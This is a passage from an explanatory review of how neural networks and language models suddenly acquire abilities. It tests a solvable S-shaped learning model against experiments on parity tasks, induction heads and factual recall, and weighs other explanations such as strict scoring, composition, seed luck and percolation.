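The solvable model also assumes that learning one skill never helps with another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, call this independence one of the main limitations of the original parity problem and the theory based on it. They changed the problem so that several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the bits that belong to the tasks those control bits select.

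In their main experiment, each of four simple tasks depended on four of 64 bits, and no two tasks shared a bit. A fifth, composite task required the parity of all 16 relevant bits. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on equal amounts of all five tasks, and trained others on the composite task alone:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Networks that learned the composite task |
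|---|---|---|
| All five tasks | 2 | 27 of 40 |
| All five tasks | 1 | 19 of 40 |
| Composite task only | 2 | 0 of 40 |

Every network with two hidden layers could train on up to 2 billion examples. Most of the 27 that succeeded needed at most 200 million. Only a fifth of their examples came from the composite task, so the networks trained on that task alone saw up to five times as many composite examples and still failed.

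In the experiment, the networks learned the four simple tasks before the composite one, and without the simple tasks they didn't learn the composite one at all. The solvable model would instead learn all five tasks at the same time, because they are equally frequent. Removing the simple tasks would raise the composite task's frequency from 20% to 100%, so the model would learn it in a fifth of the time.

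The likely reason is that the simple tasks leave the network with far fewer combinations to search. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Once a network computes the four simple parities in its first layer, its second layer only has to combine four values. But some networks with a single hidden layer also succeeded, though more slowly, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way, as Michaud and colleagues note.

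Nam and colleagues had planned to treat complex skills in language as weighted sums of independent skills. The composite parity doesn't fit that plan because, written with +1 and −1, it is the product of the four simple parities, and no weighted sum of them is correlated with it. One could add it to the model as a separate skill function, but the model would then learn it independently of the simple parities.

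The result shows that independence can fail completely, but it is unclear how common such strong dependence is outside test problems. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that people can train some specialised systems on specialised data alone. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to learn from a large collection of general text.

### Skills that share neurons

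Skills can also affect one another simply by sharing parameters, as in the domino effect that Liu and colleagues found with Adam.

Jarvis and colleagues' results suggest that sharing pathways between contexts can be the fastest way to learn. In a second task, their network had to list an object's properties in one of three contexts. Some properties were always the same and others depended on the context, so the context acted like the control bits in the parity problem. The network's learning matched that of a gated network whose context-specific pathways were each active in two contexts rather than just one. Each pathway produced some wrong outputs, which the others learned to cancel. This arrangement reduced the loss fastest, and the tendency to share grew with more contexts and more hidden layers.

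Michaud and colleagues looked for separate skills inside trained networks by removing neurons. They trained networks on two groups of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their composite. They then removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore performance on the first composite task with a little retraining. Often, performance on the second composite task partly recovered too, so the two groups had shared neurons. The overlap varied greatly with the random starting weights, and in some networks the two groups used separate neurons.

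## Do language models acquire abilities as the model predicts?

Nam and colleagues tested their model on parity tasks and left language to future work. But their formulas imply when a language model should acquire an ability. Researchers can test these predictions on checkpoints, the copies of a language model saved during training.

Suppose that a language model learns each skill independently, that all skills are equally hard, and that a share $p_k$ of the text involves skill $k$. In the solvable model, each skill's learning curve then depends on training time only through $p_k T$, which leads to four predictions:

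- Frequent skills appear before rare ones.
- A skill that is half as frequent takes twice as long to appear.
- On a logarithmic time axis, all skills have the same learning curve, shifted to the left or right.
- Models trained on the same data learn the skills in the same order, whatever their size, except that a small model may lack some skills.

### Is the order the same in every model?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* is the broadest test of the order in which language models acquire abilities. It tests checkpoints of ten models (nine in some analyses) from four families on 91 short tasks. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string, changing "run" to "running", translating a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING", combine simple tasks.

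The researchers counted a task as emerged at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right. They ranked the tasks by when they emerged in each model. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations, changes of word form and then translation. Multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came late.

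This supports the fourth prediction, but frequency may not be why the orders agree. If frequency determined the order in which models acquire abilities, changing the training data should affect the order more than changing the model's size. Amber and Crystal both have 7 billion parameters, but Amber's training data are mostly ordinary text and Crystal's lean towards code. Their orders still have a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 13 billion parameters.

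This could have other explanations. Tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place, and a small model has more of them, which could lower its correlation with a large one. The tasks might also have similar relative frequencies in both datasets. The study's hypotheses concern order and composition, not frequency, so it doesn't test the first two predictions.

It does provide some evidence about the third. In the solvable model, every skill ends at full strength, so we get the same order whether we time skills by a fixed level or by a fraction of their final level. In language models, the choice makes a large difference to how well the orders agree:

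| When a task counts as emerged | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| At 80% accuracy, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| At half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| At 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

A weak model can reach half of its best accuracy early and still be unable to do the task. The curves level off at different heights, so shifting them along the time axis won't make them match. But accuracy is not the same as skill strength, and all-or-nothing scoring can also change a curve's shape.

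### Do simple tasks come before composite ones?

The study reports 76 comparisons between composites and their parts. There were only 38 composites, so these presumably combine results from more than one model. The composite emerged no earlier than its parts in 54 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in three. All three involved giving the first letter of something. A model may sometimes be able to do such tasks with a shortcut, since "hello" and its Spanish translation "hola", for example, start with the same letter.

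The 54 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. A composite that never emerges counts as no earlier than its parts, and 12 of the 38 composites require spelling a word backwards, for which accuracy usually stayed at zero. Composites would also tend to come later even if learning the parts did nothing to help. For example, a model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets the composite right only 72% of the time, so the simple tasks pass the 80% threshold before the composite does.

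The composite parity experiment described earlier was a better test because the researchers removed the simple tasks from training and found that the networks then failed. That comparison isn't possible with existing checkpoints.

The researchers also tried to predict a composite's learning curve from the curves of tasks that the language model represents similarly. They measured similarity by comparing the model's average internal activity on prompts it had answered correctly. When the reference tasks included other composites, the average error in predicted accuracy was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they included only simple tasks, it was 0.24. Composites seem to share something that their parts lack, perhaps a mechanism for carrying out one step after another. The solvable model has no such mechanism, so its skills would have similar curves only if their frequencies were similar.

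### Induction heads

The study's checkpoints are too far apart to show when very early abilities appear. One such ability depends on induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Frida Zhu" appears in a text and "Frida" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Zhu" next.

Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, after 1 to 3 billion tokens, in models of any size with several heads and at least two layers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied what determines when they form. They trained small models on a billion tokens of web text and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. This score rose abruptly even though it gives partial credit.

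They varied the batch size $B$, which is the number of texts per update, and the context size $C$, which is the number of tokens in each text. Induction heads began to form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates with batches of 16 and 780 with batches of 512. The larger batches need fewer updates but more text, 407 million tokens instead of 46 million.

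The formula fits models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size had no significant effect on the timing, which agrees with the solvable model, where learning time doesn't depend on size. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but some of that correlation is automatic because both counts include batch size times context size.

The effect of batch size doesn't fit the solvable model, which predicts the same number of updates for any batch size $B$, and so an exponent of 0. If only the amount of text mattered, the number of updates would be inversely proportional to $B$. The measured exponent of 0.37 lies between these two cases.

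Aoyama and colleagues also varied the share of texts that contained a repeated pair of tokens, which is close to varying the skill's frequency. More repetition made the rise steeper but did not significantly change when it began. In the solvable model, doubling the frequency would halve both the delay before the rise and the time the rise takes. The rise did tend to begin earlier with more repetition (a rank correlation of −0.64), so there may have been too few runs to detect a modest shift. When only 30% of the texts contained a repetition, no induction heads formed within the billion tokens. The solvable model has no such cut-off, although a long enough delay would look the same.

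Grammar may also appear suddenly. Minniti and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2023), who studied masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. They found that attention patterns reflecting grammatical structure appear during a brief drop in the loss. But observing one such drop doesn't test the frequency rule, which would require repeating the training with different amounts of the relevant structure.

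### Facts about invented people

Experiments on factual recall vary frequency more directly. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on short biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. They tested the model on biographies with new wording, so it couldn't succeed by memorising sentences.

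The model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its loss then stayed flat, at the level achievable without information about individuals, until the model began to learn facts about particular people. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Each of $N$ equally common people has a frequency of $1/N$, so the result fits the second prediction. Zucchet and colleagues instead suggest that a model must train on several biographies of the same person to learn that the person's attributes don't change. The plateau's length isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

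Another of their experiments shows that the facts are not independent skills. They recorded the attention patterns (how much each position in a text draws on every other) of a model that had already passed the plateau. When they trained a new model from scratch and made it use these patterns, the plateau disappeared. The plateau therefore seems to come from learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute, which the model has to learn only once and can then use for everyone. In a related experiment with a changing set of people, the model learned new people more easily as training went on.

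The plateau also became shorter when some people appeared more often than others. That alone would not rule out independent skills. Suppose there are 64,000 people and the frequency of person $i$ is proportional to $i^{-0.7}$. The most common 19% then appear more often than they would under equal frequencies. A model that learned each person independently would learn these people sooner, so the average loss would start to fall earlier. It would learn everyone else later, taking 3.2 times as long to learn the rarest person as it would if everyone were equally common.

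Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the length of the plateau depends on the people who appear most often in the training data, while the speed of learning afterwards depends mainly on those who appear least often. The induction-head experiment also suggests that the two are separate, since more repetition mainly affected learning after the plateau. In the solvable model, however, a skill's own frequency determines both the length of its plateau and the speed of learning afterwards.

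### A factor that all skills share

We can get this separation from a small change to the solvable model. Suppose that all skills share the factor $a$, which could represent attention to the right part of the text, while each skill keeps its own factor $b_k$. Gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{da}{dT} = \eta\sum_k p_k\,b_k\,(S - a\,b_k), \qquad \frac{db_k}{dT} = \eta\,p_k\,a\,(S - a\,b_k)$$

While all the factors are small, they grow together at the rate $\eta S\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}$. The common skills contribute most to this sum, so they shorten the wait for all the others. Once $a$ is large, each remaining skill follows the linear model's curve at a speed proportional to its own frequency. In the example with 64,000 people, the shared wait is about a fifth as long as it would be with equal frequencies.

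*The emergence of sparse attention* analyses a toy model with a similar structure. Its input is a sequence of $T$ random tokens, each made up of $d$ numbers, and the correct output depends only on the last token. The model has to learn to attend to that token and learn the weights that convert it into the output. The weights change slowly at first because the model spreads its attention evenly over the sequence, and the attention can't improve until the weights have started to grow. Each then speeds up the other, which the paper compares to the feedback in deep linear networks. The initial plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$.

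In one of the two kinds of repetition studied, the relevant token occurs $B$ times in each sequence. The plateau then becomes $B$ times shorter, which resembles the frequency rule. The effect was weaker in a standard two-layer transformer trained with Adam, where plateau length scaled as $B^{-0.80}$, so doubling the repetitions made the plateau 1.74 times shorter instead of 2 times. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the ability emerged much later and task difficulty had a larger effect.

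The second kind repeats a token across sequences. In a share $p$ of them, the relevant token is always the same special one. The length of the plateau is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

For $d = 64$ and $p = 0.3$, this shortens the plateau by a factor of 2.5, even on test sequences without the special token. Learning about one token improves the attention the model needs for all the others. In the solvable model, giving 30% of the examples to a new skill would instead make every other skill take 1.43 times as long to appear.

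Real transformers showed the same tendency on the earlier task of recalling an item's partner from a list of pairs, which requires an induction head. Repetition within a list made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, and repetition across lists up to twice as soon. With too much repetition, the model learned strategies that failed on lists without repetition, such as choosing the most frequent answer.

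A shared factor explains the direction of these effects better than their size. If all people appear equally often in the data, the shared factor should make the plateau grow as $\sqrt{N}$, but the measured plateau in factual recall grew almost in proportion to $N$. In the transformer version of the toy task, the plateau grew as $d^{1.29}$ rather than the predicted $d^{0.5}$. Both experiments used artificial data, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had to learn.

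### What a direct test would need

Researchers have no agreed list of the skills in natural text. Minniti and colleagues tried to find skills from the training process. They trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers such as 346 in English words, and grouped the transformer's predictions that benefited from the same updates during the same periods of training. The groups that the transformer learned later tended to cover fewer predictions, in line with the multilinear model's first prediction. But number names follow a few known rules, and the method remains untested on ordinary text.

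Even with a list, we would struggle to measure how often each skill occurs. For the skill of changing "run" to "running", we could count every word ending in "-ing" or only passages that contain both forms of a verb. The two counts could differ by orders of magnitude, but the second prediction needs a definite number.

Skills in language also overlap. On any parity input, only one skill function differs from zero, whereas predicting a single word may require spelling, grammar and a fact. Suppose two skills always occur together, with frequency $p$, and their functions have a correlation of $c$. If $R_k$ stands for the product $a_k b_k$, the equation for the first skill becomes

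$$\frac{dR_1}{dT} = 2\,\eta\,p\,R_1\,\big[(S - R_1) + c\,(S - R_2)\big]$$

With $c = 0.5$, the first skill initially grows 1.5 times as fast as it would alone, but loses this advantage as the model learns the second. Its emergent time therefore depends on the second skill as well as on its own frequency. When the functions are uncorrelated, the extra term vanishes only for squared error and unlimited data. Language models use cross-entropy, which would generally link the two skills even if the functions were uncorrelated.

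No one appears to have fitted the multilinear model to a language model's learning curves. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no such study, though a single search could easily miss one. The most practical approach would be to add artificial tasks to ordinary text at known frequencies, as Huang and colleagues did in their comparison of model sizes. With closely spaced checkpoints, researchers could measure whether halving a task's frequency doubles both the time before the ability appears and the time it then takes to develop. They could also make one task more common by replacing only ordinary text, which would leave the frequencies of the other tasks unchanged. If the skills are independent, abilities on the other tasks should appear at the same time as before.

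## Which other explanations fit the same observations?

Nobody appears to have fitted the solvable model to a language model, so several other explanations for sudden abilities are still open. The suddenness could come from how researchers score a test, from luck in a training run, or from the number of things a network must learn before it can do a task at all.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The simplest alternative is that the abilities don't appear suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that strict scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an answer is $n$ tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$. If its errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^n$. With five tokens, a model that gets half its tokens right scores 3%, and one that gets 90% right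 scores 59%.

For a worked example, let the loss per token be 1 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and let it halve with each tenfold increase in size. The probability of a correct token is then $e^{-\text{loss}}$:

| Parameters | Loss per token | Tokens right | All five right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
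| 10 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the strict score stays near zero for the first two model sizes. A short test exaggerates this, because with only 100 questions the 1-billion-parameter model would score exactly zero about half the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Strict accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by counting the tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on strict accuracy.

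Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, and found that over 92% of the abilities another researcher had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use those methods. They claim that some of the reported emergent abilities are mirages, not that language models can't have any.

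This objection doesn't apply to the parity experiments, because skill strength gives partial credit and still rises abruptly. In the solvable model, strict scoring that checked only the sign of the output would remove the jump. The output on task $k$ is $R_k g_k$, and $R_k$ is positive from the start, so even the untrained model would score 100%. Neither result shows whether GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was real.

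Continuous scores can mislead too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. If a model puts all its probability on one of four options at random, its average Brier score is 1.5. If it gives each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at picking the right answer. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve on MMLU while accuracy was still at chance, and they warn that such an improvement need not mean progress on the task. A better check is to rescore the outputs with a measure that gives partial credit but doesn't reward better-calibrated guessing, such as the probability of the correct answer. On MMLU, the threshold still appeared under that measure.

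*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested because of how abilities are scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites the results of Du and colleagues in reply to the scoring objection, and argues that it matters both whether a score is continuous and what it means for mastery of the task.

### Abilities that need several parts at once

A similar formula applies when the task itself, and not just the scoring, requires several things at once. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, suppose that an ability needs $n$ parts and that a network has a fixed chance $p$ of learning each missing part at every training step. If the parts are independent and the network never forgets one, the probability that it has the whole ability after $t$ steps is

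$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With one part, this is practically the linear model's curve, which is steepest at the first step. With more parts, a wait appears. For $p = 0.01$, the formula gives these times, to the nearest step:

| Parts needed | Reaches 5% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 69 | 298 |
| 10 | 134 | 269 | 525 |
| 100 | 351 | 495 | 754 |

So composition can produce a delayed rise without any product of parameters, though rather inefficiently. Even with 100 parts, the climb from 5% to 95% takes slightly longer than the wait before it. In the earlier example with a product of two parameters, the climb was slightly shorter than the wait.

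Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw shapes of a given colour and size. The training images covered four of the eight combinations, none of which shared more than one feature with a small blue triangle. The model learned to draw the combinations it had seen, then those that differed from them in one feature, and finally, around the 40th pass through the data, the small blue triangle. Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. This score rose suddenly, while an additive score rose smoothly.

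Multiplication only partly explains why the whole score rose late. The model got the shape and size right fairly early but didn't reliably produce the right colour until late in training, which kept the whole score low until then. An S-shaped curve could explain why colour was late, and composition would then explain why the combination was late too.

The solvable model can't explain how the network drew a combination it had never seen. The model adds its skills together and has no term for an ability that depends on two others. Even if we gave the small blue triangle its own skill function, that skill's strength would never change, because the training data contained no examples of the triangle. Withholding a combination from training is therefore a good way to test the additive account against the compositional one, and in this experiment the result favoured composition.

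Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use the composition of skills to explain how abilities grow with scale. They assume that understanding a text takes several randomly chosen skills, and that increasing both parameters and data tenfold halves the avoidable loss. They then join the texts in pairs and count a pair as misunderstood if the model makes a mistake on either half. Pairing at most doubles the share of misunderstood texts, and scaling up tenfold halves it, so the larger model has the same guaranteed competence on pairs of skills as the smaller one had on single skills. A second tenfold increase gives the same guarantee for sets of four skills, and a third for sets of eight.

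With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four. That is far more than the number of texts in any training set, so the model must combine skills in ways it has never seen. But Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't predict a jump. They write that performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale and that "slow emergence" is the more correct term.

Arora and Goyal thought it would be difficult to explain emergence by analysing gradient-based training, so they start from measured scaling laws. In their position paper, Nam and colleagues contrast this kind of theory with their own, which derives sudden learning from the training equations. The two approaches answer different questions, and a network could learn each basic skill along an S-shaped curve and then combine the skills as Arora and Goyal describe.

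### Luck in the training run

Most plots of ability against model size show one trained model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group. As size increased, the most common score jumped, but the average rose more gradually, because size mainly changed a model's chance of landing in the high group.

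If failed runs score about zero, the average score at size $N$ is

$$\text{average score} = q(N)\,m(N)$$

where $q$ is the chance of success and $m$ is the average score of successful runs. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and that the chance of success is 40% for a small model and 60% for a larger one. The most common score then jumps from 0 to 90%, while the average rises only from 36% to 54%. A researcher who trained one model of each size would see a jump from 0 to 90% about 36% of the time, and a drop from 90% to 0 about 16% of the time.

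Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a language model. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% every run scored around chance or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the questions, so strict scoring didn't cause it. But the lower group mostly failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split has more to do with format than with knowledge. Restarting two layers of a trained model also introduces much less variation than training from scratch.

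Models still need a minimum size to succeed. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared with three layers in one series and with two attention heads per layer in another. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so training one model per size could make the minimum look too large.

The same pattern may occur in the parity problem, where one of the ten runs at width 10 failed to learn skill 2. The solvable model allows for some luck, because starting strengths can vary. If one run starts with 1,000 times the strength of another, at some point the first will have reached 97% of the target and the second only 3%. With more training, the second run would reach the target too.

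That remedy won't work if the failed runs have settled on a different solution. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which transformers learned to turn statements into questions. From "The dog that can't swim will bark", English forms "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules fit all the question examples in the training data. On new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, while three-layer models clustered around 70%. The solvable model has only one solution for each skill, so it can't produce this split. Training the failed runs for longer would show whether they are only slower or have learned a different solution.

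### Knowledge that suddenly connects

Percolation theory studies how small clusters join up as random links form between points. Below a critical number of links there are only small clusters, and above it one giant cluster contains a substantial share of all the points. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies this to skills. Two skills are linked if the model can combine them, and a task becomes possible when the skills it needs belong to the giant cluster. If each skill has $c$ links on average, the share $\gamma$ of skills in that cluster satisfies

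$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-c\gamma}$$

For $c$ up to 1, the only solution is zero. The share is 18% at 1.1 links per skill, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. If a task needs four skills, the chance that all of them are in the cluster is about $\gamma^4$, or 0.1%, 12% and 40% at the same three points. If a test mixes tasks with different requirements, its total score averages over several such curves and rises more smoothly.

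Lubana and colleagues used percolation to explain results from transformers trained on an artificial language. In their version, links connect objects with properties, such as "ball" with "red". In a random network of this type, with $n$ objects and $m$ properties, a giant cluster appears after about $\sqrt{nm}$ links. With 900 objects and 400 properties, that is about 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs. The transformer could then infer from connected examples that many pairs absent from its training data are also valid.

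Changing the number of properties would help distinguish percolation from S-shaped learning. With four times as many properties, the percolation threshold would only double. If each pair were an independent skill and all pairs were equally common, each would be a quarter as frequent and would take four times as long to appear in the solvable model. Percolation can't explain the parity experiment, because the five tasks share no relevant bits and there is nothing to connect, but it could apply to language.

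### Thresholds in the loss

Du and colleagues use the loss threshold described earlier to redefine emergence. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition doesn't explain why there is a threshold.

S-shaped learning in stages would also produce thresholds in the loss. In the five-skill problem, the total loss just before a skill appears is 12.5 times the combined frequency of that skill and all the rarer ones. Skill 2 therefore appears at a loss of about 5.1, skill 3 at 2.6, skill 4 at 1.4 and skill 5 at 0.6. Finding such a threshold in a language model is not evidence against the solvable model.

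Two multiple-choice exams and two sets of maths problems share one threshold, a loss of about 2.2, which is harder to explain. In the solvable model, this would be a coincidence unless all four depend on the same skill or on equally rare ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump on MMLU to learning the multiple-choice format. But in Du and colleagues' experiments, scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning. They think the difference is due to how hard the questions are.

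Researchers could test whether total loss determines when the ability appears by adding more exam-style text to the training data. If it does, the threshold should stay near 2.2. If the frequency of exam-style text determines it instead, the ability should appear at a higher total loss. Du and colleagues didn't make this comparison, since they kept the mixture of training data fixed and limited their conclusion to that case.

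### A change in the favoured solution

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains stages in another way. It starts from Bayesian inference, in which every setting of the weights has a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. Two kinds of solution can compete, one simple and one complex. With $n$ examples, the favoured solution is the one with the lowest value of

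$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is its loss per example. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how complex the solution is, and it is lower when many changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. The first term grows faster than the second, so a more complex solution with a lower loss eventually wins.

Suppose the complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example and a $\lambda$ that is higher by 5. The two solutions are equally probable at about 4,200 examples, and beyond that the complex one quickly becomes far more probable. A rare skill reduces the average loss less, so it needs more data. In the parity problem, skill 5 is 13 times rarer than skill 1. If we divide the difference in loss by 13, the two solutions become equally probable at about 74,000 examples, 18 times as many. The data version of the solvable model predicts 13 times as many, so the two theories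 give similar spacing here.

In this formula, $n$ is the number of examples, not training steps, so the theory offers an explanation for thresholds in dataset size, which S-shaped curves do not. To apply it to training time, we must also assume that gradient descent behaves somewhat like Bayesian inference on a growing dataset. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at many points in the training of small transformers and used its rises and falls to divide training into stages.

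A rise in $\lambda$ would fit both theories, since a network that slowly escapes from a saddle point also starts to use more of its parameters. Changing the starting weights would better distinguish them, because the wait near a saddle point depends on those weights, while the switch in the Bayesian calculation depends only on the data and the two solutions. In the linear-network simulations of Nam and colleagues, changing the starting weights alone removed the step, which fits slow escape better. Nobody has shown that the same holds for abilities in language models.

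### Which explanations can be true together?

Several of these explanations could apply to one ability. Each part of a task might follow an S-shaped curve, for instance, while the whole task has to wait for the slowest part and a strict test makes the final rise look steeper still. The table shows which resource each explanation covers and whether it can be combined with S-shaped learning:

| Explanation | Training time | Dataset size | Parameter count | Compatible with S-shaped learning? |
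|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped learning | Yes | No | No, unless larger models learn faster or train longer | – |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it can't explain jumps in skill strength |
| Composition | Yes | Yes, when more data improves the parts | Yes, but gradually | Yes for the parts, but not if all skills are independent |
| Luck in the training run | Possibly, if some runs start later | Yes, through the share of relevant data | Yes | Yes if failed runs are late, no if they have learned another solution |
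| Percolation | Yes, if training keeps adding new links | Yes | Only if larger models form more links | Yes for single links, but not if all skills are independent |
| Loss threshold | Yes | Yes, when each example is used once | Yes | Yes, because learning in stages produces such thresholds |
| Singular learning theory | Only by analogy | Yes | Not directly | Yes for data, but the two compete over training time |
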